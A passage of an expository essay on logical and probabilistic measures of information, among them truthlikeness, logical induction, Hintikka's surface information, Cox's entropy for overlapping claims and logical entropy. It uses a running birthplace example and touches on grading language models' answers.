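This system weakens the paradox but does not remove it. "P" is true in two of the three states, so it has only 0.58 bits. "P and not P" still has more information than either of its halves, because it entails both. A description that makes every basic sentence contradictory is true in only one state, so no claim that could be true has more information. However, a contradiction on one subject no longer has more information than every other claim. "P, Q and R" has 1.75 bits, slightly more than "P and not P".

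Whether the additional states make sense depends on what they describe. If one database record gives a person's birthplace as Paris and another gives it as Cairo, "both Paris and Cairo" is an informative description of the records because it shows where they conflict, even though the person cannot have been born in both cities. Gorsky has in mind such intermediate stages, in which someone has received conflicting reports and has not yet sorted them out.

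Some philosophers believe that certain contradictions are true. In *A classical prejudice*, Allo (2010) shows that this view is compatible with Floridi's requirement that information be true. To rule out contradictory information, one would also have to require that information not be false, which on this view is a separate condition. Floridi's solution therefore relies on classical logic as well as on the truth requirement.

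### Leaving contradictions out

A simpler answer is to measure only claims that could be true. Shannon's theory avoids the paradox this way, because it assigns probability only to messages that can occur. Floridi mentions precedents in two other fields. In decision theory, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey excluded impossible outcomes. In information systems, others assigned zero information to inconsistent statements.

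Negro and Pistoia-Reda, in *The contradiction puzzle for logicality* (2025), reached a similar rule from linguistics. Some linguists argue that speakers reject sentences such as "Some students but John smoke" because their grammar makes them contradictory, and so uninformative. Linguists also observe that people often prefer the more informative reading of a sentence. They take "John ate pasta or broccoli" to mean that he ate only one, which is true in fewer situations than the reading that allows both. If excluding more situations always made a sentence more informative, contradictions would be the most informative sentences, and the first explanation would fail. Negro and Pistoia-Reda therefore propose that a sentence is informative only if it is true in at least one possible world. Among such sentences, those that exclude more alternatives are more informative.

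This rule keeps all of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's values except those for contradictions. It also suits a model that lacks the correct answer, because it depends on which claims could be true rather than which are true. But it breaks the condition that a claim has at least as much content as any claim it entails. "Both Paris and Cairo" entails "Paris" but now has less content. Limiting the condition to claims that could be true seems a minor concession.

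A more important limit is that content still does not depend on truth, so a model scored on it could do well by naming a city at random. To prevent that, the score must depend on truth, or at least on credence.

### Truthlikeness

Philosophers of science have long tried to combine truth with content. Popper thought science could progress through a series of false theories, as long as each came closer to the truth than the one before. Truth alone cannot measure this closeness because it would rank a tautology as high as the best true theory, and content alone cannot because it would rank a contradiction first. Popper called the combination verisimilitude, and later writers also call it truthlikeness.

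As Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) explains, Popper compared theories by what they entail. Theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if A entails every truth that B entails, and B entails every falsehood that A entails. A is closer if it also entails a truth that B does not, or avoids a falsehood that B entails.

In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory, because any improvement in one respect brings a loss in the other.

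Suppose first that A entails a truth t that B does not. Since A is false, it also entails some falsehood f, and so it entails the false conjunction "t and f". A therefore entails a falsehood that B does not, because B would have to entail t to entail the conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* begins with this case.

Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* gives the other half of the argument. Suppose that B entails a falsehood g that A does not, and let f again be a falsehood that A entails. "If f, then g" counts as true because f is false, and B entails it because B entails g. If A also entailed it, A would entail g, since A entails f. But A does not entail g, so "if f, then g" is a truth that B entails and A does not.

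If the birthplace is Paris, "Lyon" ought to be closer to the truth than "Cairo". "Lyon" entails the truth "Europe", which "Cairo" does not. But "Lyon" also entails the falsehood "Europe, and specifically Lyon", which "Cairo" does not, so Popper's definition cannot rank the two. The definition still ranks "Paris" above "Lyon". Mapping Ignorance therefore overstates the theorem when it says that the relation fails whenever at least one of the theories is false.

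The similarity measures that followed use distances between possible states instead of counting consequences. The usual distance between two complete descriptions is the share of basic sentences on which they disagree. Ilkka Niiniluoto, one of the philosophers who developed this approach, considered the nearest and farthest states that a claim allows. As Cevolani presents it, the "min-max" measure is one minus a weighted average of those two distances. Partial truth is one minus the larger distance.

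To apply these measures to the birthplace example, let the distance from Paris be 1/3 for Lyon (same country), 2/3 for Milan (same continent) and 1 for Cairo. The min-max scores below weight the nearest and farthest states equally.

| Claim | Min-max | Partial truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Europe | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Somewhere | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Milan | 0.33 | 0.33 |
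| Cairo | 0 | 0 |

Both measures rank "Lyon" above "Cairo", as Popper wanted. Neither formula covers contradictions, which allow no states, so we again have to stipulate a score of zero for them. The results also depend on the chosen distances. In kilometres, Milan is about a fifth as far from Paris as Cairo is, so "Milan" would score about 0.80 instead of 0.33.

Cevolani argues that partial truth best captures what Floridi intended. It gives tautologies zero, and it measures how much information about the truth a claim conveys, even if the claim is false. Min-max instead gives the tautology "somewhere" 0.50, which is strange for a measure of information. Cevolani explains that a tautology amounts to suspending judgement, which is better than accepting a serious falsehood.

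That feature is an advantage for grading a model's answers. Under partial truth, a claim that could be true never scores lower than a weaker claim that it entails. "Lyon" does at least as well as "France" wherever the person was born, so a model would always do best to name a city, however unsure it was. Under min-max, if the person was born in Paris, "Lyon" scores below "France" and "Cairo" scores below "somewhere", so a wrong guess can score lower than a vague answer.

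## Mathematical claims, which these measures count as empty

A claim's content depends on which possible cases it excludes, and a true mathematical claim excludes none. 17 × 19 is 323 in every possible case, so "17 × 19 = 323" has a cont of 0 and an inf of 0 bits, the same as "somewhere". Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver already knows every such result, and they considered "the three medians of a triangle meet in one point" equally empty for someone who has the axioms of Euclidean geometry.

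False mathematical claims have the opposite problem. "17 × 19 = 324" is true in no possible case, so it is equivalent to a contradiction and has a cont of 1, which makes it as informative as a claim can be. Floridi's measure doesn't help, because it gives both the right and wrong answers a score of 0.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared their ideal receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which no actual gas matches. They allowed that in another sense "17 × 19 = 323" might carry a lot of information for some people, but set that sense aside.

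A value of zero can be useful in engineering. In *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory*, Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) study a sender who wants to transmit as few bits as possible while still enabling a receiver to prove a certain claim. The sender can leave out whatever the receiver can deduce, and experiments on synthetic data suggested that this significantly reduces the number of bits sent. But a receiver who cannot finish the deduction in time needs the conclusion as well.

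### Coherence requires omniscience

Credences run into the same difficulty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose that it is. The claim is then true in every possible case, so every other claim entails it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Since a claim is never more probable than one it entails:

P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7)

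Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit, without having calculated it. The argument works for every mathematical truth, so coherent credences give each one probability 1 and each mathematical falsehood probability 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

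The betting argument leads to the same result. Someone with a credence of 0.10 in the claim about the digit would accept $10 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. If it is true, the seller loses $90 in every possible case, and the buyer only needs to calculate the digit beforehand. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the argument implausibly strong. Tests for sure losses in a language model's probabilities can avoid this difficulty. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes building the claims from a known list of cases, so that the tester knows every entailment in advance.

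No computer can be omniscient in this way. First-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine for every claim whether it follows from given premises. Even where a procedure exists, it may take too long.

The birthplace example can illustrate the problem. Suppose the cities are numbered Paris 1, Lyon 2, Milan 3 and Cairo 4, and a reliable quizmaster gives the clue "the number of the birthplace is the last digit of 3¹⁰⁰". The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, the digit is 1 and the birthplace is Paris. A coherent model that trusted the clue would be certain of "Paris" as soon as it read the clue. A real model might stay at 0.50 until it had done the arithmetic, which seems reasonable.

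The condition that equivalent claims get equal values should apply to a real reasoner only once it can recognise that the claims are equivalent. All mathematical truths are true in the same possible cases, so they are all equivalent. Without this limit, the condition would require equal credence in "17 × 19 = 323" and in every unproved conjecture that happens to be true.

### A conjecture proved in November 2026

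In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is how much the polynomial's value changes, on average, when that variable flips. According to the conjecture, however many variables the polynomial has, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree.

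Aaronson and Ambainis showed that if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs, except on a small fraction of strings.

PSI (Physical Superintelligence), a startup, announced its result in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* on 6 November 2026. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step. The final version shows that, for a fixed variance, some variable of a bounded polynomial of degree d has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

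This result belongs to a chain of claims like "Paris", "France" and "Europe". The specific bound of 1/d⁶ entails the conjecture, and the conjecture entails that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on random inputs. That entails that they have none when they must look at the input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Four researchers at Stanford proved this last claim in August 2026. The credences below are invented, but an expert could reasonably have held them in September.

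| Claim | Possible credence in September 2026 | Coherent credence | cont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of at least about 1/d⁶ | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| The conjecture | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| No exponential advantage on random inputs | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| No such advantage with a fixed number of parallel rounds | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The expert never gives a claim less credence than a claim that entails it, as the rule for nested claims requires. These credences are still incoherent, because all four claims are true in every possible case.

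Aaronson discussed a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, then added that they had retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw in one step. Anyone following the news therefore had grounds to raise their credence in the conjecture and then lower it, though its content by these measures was zero throughout.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* believing the 2026 proof before understanding it, because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone over it and understood it. Both reasons are ordinary evidence about what a program and some people did. A useful account of mathematical credences has to allow for such evidence as well as deduction.

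### Surface and depth information

In 1934 the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel put the puzzle as a dilemma. An inference is invalid if its premises do not contain its conclusion, but if they do, we learn nothing new from it. Hintikka later called the lack of an answer a "scandal of deduction".

Hintikka's answer was to distinguish two kinds of information. *Hintikka on Information and Deduction* (Sagüillo, 2014) explains that depth information is everything that logic could extract from a sentence, while surface information is only the part given explicitly. Surface information takes into account possibilities that Hintikka, in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, calls "merely apparent", which only reasoning can eliminate, while depth information leaves them out.

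The quizmaster's clue is a simplified case. Each city starts with a weight of 0.25. At first the clue does not visibly exclude any city. A little reasoning eliminates Lyon and Cairo, because every power of 3 is odd. Working out the last digit then eliminates Milan.

| Stage of reasoning | Cities still open | Surface cont | Surface inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue read | All four | 0 | 0 bits |
| Powers of 3 are odd | Paris and Milan | 0.50 | 1 bit |
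| The last digit is 1 | Paris | 0.75 | 2 bits |

The clue's depth information is 2 bits at every stage. Its surface information grows as the reasoner works and reaches 2 bits at the end.

Hintikka's own method applies to sentences of first-order logic. It replaces the four cities with constituents, which describe kinds of possible world up to a certain depth. The depth of a sentence is the length of its longest chain of nested, connected uses of "every" and "some". "Everyone has a parent" has a depth of 2. The thesis *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form* shows that the vast majority of constituents contain a hidden inconsistency. No procedure finds every inconsistency, so depth information cannot be calculated, although surface information can. Hintikka considered it nearly absurd to rely only on a measure that people cannot always calculate, since the measure is meant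 to help them review what they know.

On this account, surface information grows through steps that introduce new individuals into an argument. For example, to get from "everyone has a parent" to "everyone has a grandparent", one takes a person and one of their parents, then introduces a parent of that parent.

Sagüillo objects that Hintikka has found only one kind of information. On this view, the conclusion was already in the premises, and deduction gives a person knowledge that it was there. This seems right about what a claim means, but in practice a model that has read the clue and not yet worked it out still needs a way to express how far it has got.

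### Reasoning without "every" and "some"

D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) make a different objection in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. Propositional logic deals only with whole claims joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In Hintikka's system, surface and depth information always coincide for such claims, so propositional reasoning never adds information. Hintikka justified this on the grounds that a mechanical procedure can settle every case by writing out a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false.

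A truth table for n basic claims has 2ⁿ rows. For 100 claims, a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods work on many particular problems, but computer scientists widely believe that no method is fast on all of them. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore use Hintikka's argument against his own system, since a measure that nobody can calculate in practice is hardly more useful than one that can't be calculated even in principle.

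D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading inferences by their use of "virtual information", meaning assumptions that the premises do not contain but that the reasoner has to adopt temporarily. For example, someone with the premises "if Paris, then France" and "if Lyon, then France" can infer "France" directly when given "Paris". Given only "Paris or Lyon", they have to suppose first that the city is Paris, and then that it is not and so must be Lyon. Each supposition leads to "France", but neither is among the premises. The two count the direct inference as uninformative and the one that needs suppositions as informative.

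Allowing more layers of temporary assumptions gives stronger logics. Each can be run in feasible time, although the time increases with each layer, and together they approach full propositional logic. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic. The approach explains better than Hintikka's why ordinary reasoning can be hard. But it grades the difficulty of inferences that someone can make, and doesn't provide a way to set confidence in a claim that is still undecided.

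### Credences for limited reasoners

*On Learning to Prove* (2019) proposes giving credences to Hintikka's constituents, including those that may turn out to be inconsistent. Logically equivalent claims can then have different probabilities, and new information changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The drawback is that the table of credences grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the sentences.

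Others relaxed the rules of probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that when one claim entails another, a reasoner need not give the second at least as much credence as the first until the reasoner has established the entailment. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences under consideration. Under either proposal, a model can be coherent without having worked out the quizmaster's clue. However, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out about Hacking's approach, allowing a reasoner to be uncertain does not determine which credence it should choose before it has a proof.

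### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must buy and sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems, and by day n it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

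Traders buy and sell based on the prices so far. A trader counts as efficiently computable if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make it jump from buying to selling.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all the worlds that the published theorems have not yet ruled out, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only a limited sum before the theorem appears. After that, each share it buys brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so its total profit has no limit.

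The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. It is weaker than the usual ban on sure losses because it rules out only unlimited gains by traders with limited computing power. For example, a gambler who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can still win a bet on it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. This is possible because the continuity rule ensures that a trader who buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one does neither at some price in between. The program combines more and more traders into a single trader and finds prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

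Prices that meet the criterion converge, and their limits are coherent. If one claim provably entails another, its limiting price is no higher than the other's. Suppose the prices of "Paris" and "France" settled at 60 and 50 cents even though it was already a theorem that "Paris" entails "France". A trader could then sell a share in "Paris" and buy one in "France" for a sure profit of at least 10 cents, as in the betting argument for coherence. The trader could repeat this every day, so the market would fail the criterion.

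Prices can also become accurate before the claims are proved. A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 without there being a general proof that it does. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take a very long time to check. The price of the nth claim on day n still approaches $1, because otherwise a trader could profit from the pattern. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the day-n price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

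These guarantees barely constrain prices on any particular day. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion, so "Paris" could cost more than "France" for the first million days. For a single conjecture such as Aaronson and Ambainis's, the criterion guarantees only that the price will eventually approach $1 if a proof exists. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor and their algorithm as impractical.

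No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also guarantee that its credence in every true claim of the form "every number has this property" approaches 1 as it checks the numbers one by one, though one might want both.

### Confidence without proof

Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss the older principle that a reasoner should avoid extreme credences in mathematical claims without a proof. A result about multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers illustrates the danger. The multiplication takes roughly n to the power ω steps when n is large, and the value of ω had been open since the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was exactly 2, but OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4.

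One mistaken belief does not show that mathematicians are badly calibrated. Testing that would require collecting many of their credences in unproved claims and comparing them with later proofs and refutations. The same test would work for a language model. But the case does show the value of a less specific answer. Anyone who gave "ω = 2" a credence of 0.95 was committed to giving "ω is less than 2.3" at least as much, and this weaker claim was true even though "ω = 2" turned out to be false.

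## Cox's entropy for claims that overlap

A less specific answer is less likely to be wrong, but it leaves part of the question open. Shannon entropy can measure how much remains open. The earlier split between country and city also extends to continents.

### From continent to city

In the birthplace example, the continent is Europe with a credence of 0.90 or Africa with 0.10, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the continent is Africa, the city can only be Cairo. If it is Europe, the country is France with a probability of 0.75/0.90, or 5/6, and Italy with 1/6. The entropy between those two countries is 0.650 bits, and weighting it by the 0.90 credence in Europe adds 0.585 bits. The choice between Paris and Lyon adds the rest of the total entropy.

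| Question | Entropy (bits) | Still open afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent? | 0.469 | 1.274 |
| Which country, given the continent? | 0.585 | 0.689 |
| Which city, given the country? | 0.689 | 0 |
| Total | 1.743 | |

The total does not depend on the order in which someone learns the continent, country and city. Learning the city first gives all 1.743 bits, and the country and continent then add no information.

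In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, the physicist Cox (1961) explained such amounts through the game of twenty questions. A player can find a whole number between 1 and 32 with five yes-or-no questions if each one halves the remaining possibilities, and the entropy of the number is 5 bits. "Is it Paris?" is such a question because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Asking about Paris, then Lyon, then Milan takes 1.75 questions on average, while asking "Europe?", "France?" and "Paris?" in that order takes 2.65, because the answer to "Europe?" is so predictable that it provides less than half a bit.

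Cox derived an entropy formula for lists where one claim entails another, such as "Paris", "France" and "not France". Working level by level does not help with a mixed list like this.

### A raffle with overlapping memberships

Cox imagined a raffle with W tickets, all equally likely to win. Finding the winning ticket takes log₂ W bits. Members of various societies, such as the Board of Trade and the League of Women Voters, hold all the tickets. Suppose first that nobody belongs to two societies. One can then find the winner in two steps, first the society and then the ticket. If the members of society i hold wᵢ tickets, the last step takes log₂ wᵢ bits. Let aᵢ be the claim that a member of society i holds the winning ticket, and let H be the entropy of the first step. Then

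H + Σ P(aᵢ) log₂ wᵢ = log₂ W

Since wᵢ is P(aᵢ) × W, this equation leads directly to Shannon's formula for H.

Cox then allowed people to join more than one society. The sum now counts some tickets twice, because a ticket held by someone in both the Board of Trade and the League appears under each. Cox therefore subtracted a term for every pair of societies. This overcorrects for people who belong to three, so Cox added a term back for every triple, and so on with alternating signs. The result is

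H = −Σ P(aᵢ) log₂ P(aᵢ) + Σ P(aᵢaⱼ) log₂ P(aᵢaⱼ) − Σ P(aᵢaⱼaₖ) log₂ P(aᵢaⱼaₖ) + …

Here aᵢaⱼ is the claim that aᵢ and aⱼ are both true, and each pair or triple appears once. If the claims exclude one another, every combination has probability zero and only Shannon's formula remains. The claims may overlap, but at least one of them must be true in every case. Otherwise W does not cancel, and the entropy depends on the number of tickets.

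Suppose there are eight tickets. Members of the Board of Trade hold six and members of the League hold four, including two held by people who belong to both. The probabilities are 0.75 for the Board, 0.50 for the League and 0.25 for both. The formula gives 0.311 + 0.500 − 0.500 = 0.311 bits.

### Stronger claims add nothing

Cox's most important theorem for nested claims is that a claim adds nothing to the entropy of a set if it entails another claim in the set.

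To prove it, let b entail a. Each term of the formula that includes b but not a has a matching term with the same claims plus a. Since a is true whenever b is, adding a excludes no cases, so the two terms have the same probability. But the matching term combines one more claim, so the two have opposite signs and cancel. Every term that includes b belongs to exactly one such pair, so b disappears from the result.

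"Paris", "France" and "not France" cover every case, and "Paris" entails "France".

| Combination | Probability | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | +0.500 |
| France | 0.75 | +0.311 |
| Not France | 0.25 | +0.500 |
| Paris and France | 0.50 | −0.500 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.811 |

A list containing only "France" and "not France" also has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The theorem also applies to duplicates. "The capital of France" entails "Paris", so adding "The capital of France" to a list that already contains "Paris" doesn't change the entropy.

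### Weaker claims remove too much

The same theorem has an unwelcome consequence. When someone adds a weaker claim to a list, every claim that entails it stops counting.

| List | Claims that still count | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The four cities | Paris, Lyon, Milan, Cairo | 1.743 |
| Add "France" | France, Milan, Cairo | 1.054 |
| Add "Europe" | Europe, Cairo | 0.469 |
| Add "somewhere" | Somewhere | 0 |

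The model's credences are the same in every row, so Cox's entropy fails two of the five tests as a measure of uncertainty about the city. Adding an entailed claim changes the entropy, and the entropy can reach zero while the city is still unknown.

Cox proved that a set of claims has zero entropy if any claim in it is certain, because every other claim that could be true entails the certain one. He acknowledged that "the uncertainty does not vanish with the entropy" and concluded that the extended entropy no longer measures uncertainty. He still thought it useful as a measure of information, and defended the extension on the grounds that it leaves every previously defined entropy unchanged.

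The values make sense if the list contains the answers someone would accept. A person who accepts "France" as well as the four cities is in effect asking which country it was. A person who also accepts "somewhere" can get a true answer that provides no information. The formula therefore describes how demanding a question is, and a grader of language models who accepts vaguer answers makes the question less demanding.

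### Systems of propositions

Cox went on to work with systems of claims instead of lists. An ordinary deductive system starts with axioms and adds everything they entail, whereas Cox's systems start with claims that cover every case and add everything that entails one of them. The system that starts with "France" and "not France" also contains "Paris", "Lyon", "Milan" and "Cairo". It does not contain "Europe", which entails neither of the starting claims.

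Many lists generate the same system, but by the theorem they all have the same entropy. One can therefore calculate the entropy from the weakest claims alone, which Cox called the irreducible set.

Two systems can combine in two ways. Their conjunction contains the claims that belong to both, and their disjunction contains the claims that belong to either. Take the systems for "France or not?" and "Paris or not?". The weakest claims in their conjunction are "Paris", "Lyon" and "not France", with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The weakest claims in their disjunction are "France" and "not Paris". These have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.50 and overlap only in Lyon, with 0.25, so the entropy is 0.311 bits, as in the raffle. Cox showed that the four entropies always balance:

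H(A and B) + H(A or B) = H(A) + H(B)

In this case, 1.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 + 1.

When both systems come from partitions, the entropy of their disjunction is the mutual information, the average amount that the answer to one question reveals about the other. Learning whether the birthplace is Paris reduces the uncertainty about whether it is in France from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.5 bits.

A particular answer can still increase the uncertainty. If the birthplace turns out not to be Paris, the credence in "France" falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and the uncertainty about France rises to one bit. In Cox's example, a blindfolded man takes two balls, one in each hand, from a bag with one white ball and two black ones. The ball in his left hand is more likely to be black than white, but learning that it is black makes the colour of the other ball harder to guess, because black and white are then equally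 likely.

### Questions as sets of claims

In 1979 Cox defined a question as the set of all claims that answer it. Knuth's *What is a Question?* (2002) developed this idea with an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the possible theft of the Queen of Hearts' tarts. Any answer to "who stole the tarts?" also answers "did Alice steal them?". For example, "the Knave of Hearts stole them" entails "Alice did not". In general, one question answers another if every claim that answers the first also answers the second. "Which city?" therefore answers "which country?", which answers "which continent?", just as "Paris" entails "France" and "France" entails "Europe".

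Knuth distinguished real questions, which have a true answer, from vain ones, which do not. "Who stole the tarts?" is vain if nobody did. With four cities as possible birthplaces, Knuth counted 167 possible questions, of which 114 have a true answer whichever city is correct. With eight cities, there would be more than 10²² questions.

Any two questions have a joint question, which asks both, and a common question, which asks what they have in common. These correspond to Cox's conjunction and disjunction, respectively. But Knuth showed that questions don't generally have negations, so they don't obey all the rules that claims do.

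Probability can be understood as the degree to which one claim entails another. In *Measuring Questions*, Knuth similarly defines relevance as the degree to which one question answers another. Knuth assumes that the relevance of the simplest questions depends only on the probabilities of the claims behind them. Using a theorem by János Aczél and colleagues, Knuth concludes that the relevance of a partition question must be its Shannon entropy, as long as small probabilities make only small contributions. A sum rule with alternating signs then extends the measure to overlapping answers and reproduces Cox's general formula.

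Knuth also concludes that this rules out other kinds of entropy, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, likewise holds that the logic of inquiry fixes a unique ranking of questions. But the structure of questions alone does not require Shannon entropy. Aczél's theorem assumes that the entropies of independent questions add up, whereas the additivity Knuth derives concerns answers that exclude one another. Logical entropy, the probability that two independent draws give different answers, has that kind of additivity too. Shannon entropy is the only choice if the entropies of independent questions must also add up.

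van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2017), in *Inquiry Calculus and the Issue of Negative Higher Order Informations*, turned relevance into a number between 0 and 1 for ordinary partition questions:

relevance of X to Y = mutual information of X and Y ÷ entropy of Y

"Which country?" has a relevance of 0.60 to "which city?", and "which continent?" has a relevance of 0.27. "Which city?" has a relevance of 1 to both, because the city determines the country and the continent. A question that accepts "somewhere" as an answer has a relevance of 0. This is correct because the asker learns nothing from the answer, although the same zero was misleading as a measure of uncertainty about the city.

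*Questions, relevance and relative entropy* defines a question differently, as a request for information, and presents its theory as a complement to Cox's.

### Negative amounts of information

Cox proved that entropy is never negative for claims that exclude one another, or for the disjunction of two partitions. It can be negative for three overlapping claims. For example, "not Paris", "not Lyon" and "France" together cover every case, and none entails another. They contribute 0.500, 0.311 and 0.311 bits respectively. The first two overlap in Milan and Cairo, the first and third in Lyon, and the second and third in Paris. Each overlap subtracts 0.500 bits, which leaves a total of −0.38 bits.

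The sum rule gives a value of −0.38 bits to the information that three questions about a birthplace share: "Paris or not?", "Lyon or not?" and "France or not?". By itself, the answer about Paris provides 0.31 bits about France. It provides 0.69 bits to someone who already knows whether the birthplace is Lyon, because once Lyon is ruled out, "France" and "Paris" are either both true or both false. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.38, which is negative because the answers about Paris and Lyon provide more information about France together than the sum of what each provides separately.

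That is useful to know, but such a number can't measure shared information or relevance. It also ranks questions in the wrong order. A question that asks for one of these three claims scores below 0, even though any answer tells the asker something, while a question that accepts "somewhere" scores 0.

One response is to accept negative values. Knuth (2018) notes in *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* that values can be negative if they don't have to preserve the order of the elements they measure. This keeps the sum rule, but a more demanding question need not have a higher value.

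Other researchers have looked for different measures. Finn and Lizier (2019), in *Generalised Measures of Multivariate Information Content*, point out that the usual Venn diagrams of entropy mislead when an area can be negative, and construct measures that such diagrams can represent accurately for any number of variables. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) separates redundancy (information that several sources each provide) from synergy (information they provide only together), and the resulting terms cannot be negative. It also reports that researchers still disagree about the basic definitions.

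Van Erp and colleagues stay closer to Cox. They call a question ambiguous if more than one of its answers can be true, and they average over the permitted answers instead of subtracting the overlaps. Each of the four birthplaces makes exactly two of the three claims true, so dividing the sum of the separate contributions, 1.123 bits, by two gives 0.56 bits, the average information in a true answer that the respondent picks at random. Van Erp and colleagues add that relevance always involves just two questions, however complicated each may be, so it never requires the three-way terms that can be negative.

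This solves the sign problem, but the new value no longer follows from the sum rule, which still gives −0.38. The new value also depends on how the respondent chooses among true answers. Suppose the respondent says "France" for Paris and Lyon and "not Paris" for Milan and Cairo. A listener who knows this habit can tell from the answer whether the birthplace is in France, and so gets 0.81 bits from the same three claims.

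## Ellerman's logical entropy, and scoring every claim at once

Logical entropy is the probability that two independent draws from a distribution give different answers. Suppose the model names a birthplace twice, each time choosing at random according to its credences. It names Paris both times with probability 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, Lyon with 0.0625, Milan with 0.0225 and Cairo with 0.01. The two answers therefore match with probability 0.345 and differ with probability 0.655. For any partition,

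h = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

In *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, Ellerman (2021) interprets this number as a count of distinctions. A distinction is an ordered pair of possibilities that a partition puts in different classes. Four equally likely cities form 16 ordered pairs, including 4 that pair a city with itself. "Which city?" distinguishes the other 12, so its logical entropy is 12/16, or 0.75. "Which country?" does not distinguish Paris from Lyon, which removes two more pairs and leaves 10/16, or 0.625. If the cities are not equally likely, each pair's weight is the product of its two probabilities. With the model's credences, logical entropy is 0.655 for the city, 0.405 for the country and 0.180 for the continent.

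The formula is much older than the name "logical entropy". Corrado Gini published it in 1912 as an "index of mutability". Alan Turing used the sum of squares, which he called the repeat rate, to break codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Edward Simpson, who also worked there, proposed the same sum in 1949 as a measure of how far a few species dominate a population. According to their colleague I. J. Good, Simpson left out Turing's name for fear of breaching security. Good thought no one person deserved the credit, because any statistician who wanted such a measure "would have taken about two seconds" to suggest it. Ecologists now call 1 − Σp² the Gini–Simpson index, and economists use Σp² to measure how concentrated an industry is.

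### Comparison with Shannon entropy

Both entropies are zero only when one answer has all the credence, and both are highest when all n answers have equal credence. The maximum logical entropy is 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1, while the maximum Shannon entropy grows without limit as n increases. Going from 100 equally likely cities to 1,000 raises logical entropy only from 0.99 to 0.999, but it raises Shannon entropy from 6.6 bits to 10.

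Ellerman interprets Shannon entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to make the same distinctions. The two measures can disagree about which forecast is more uncertain. An even split between Paris and Lyon has a logical entropy of 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 of a forecast with 0.70 for Paris and 0.10 for each of the other three cities. But the even split has a lower Shannon entropy, 1 bit compared with 1.36 bits for the other forecast, which spreads its probability over more cities.

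Logical entropy also splits into levels. The continent contributes 0.180, the country within the continent 0.225 and the city within the country 0.250, for a total of 0.655. But the weights differ from Shannon's. Shannon entropy multiplies the uncertainty between Paris and Lyon by 0.75, the credence in France, while logical entropy multiplies it by 0.75², because both draws must land in France to differ only in the city.

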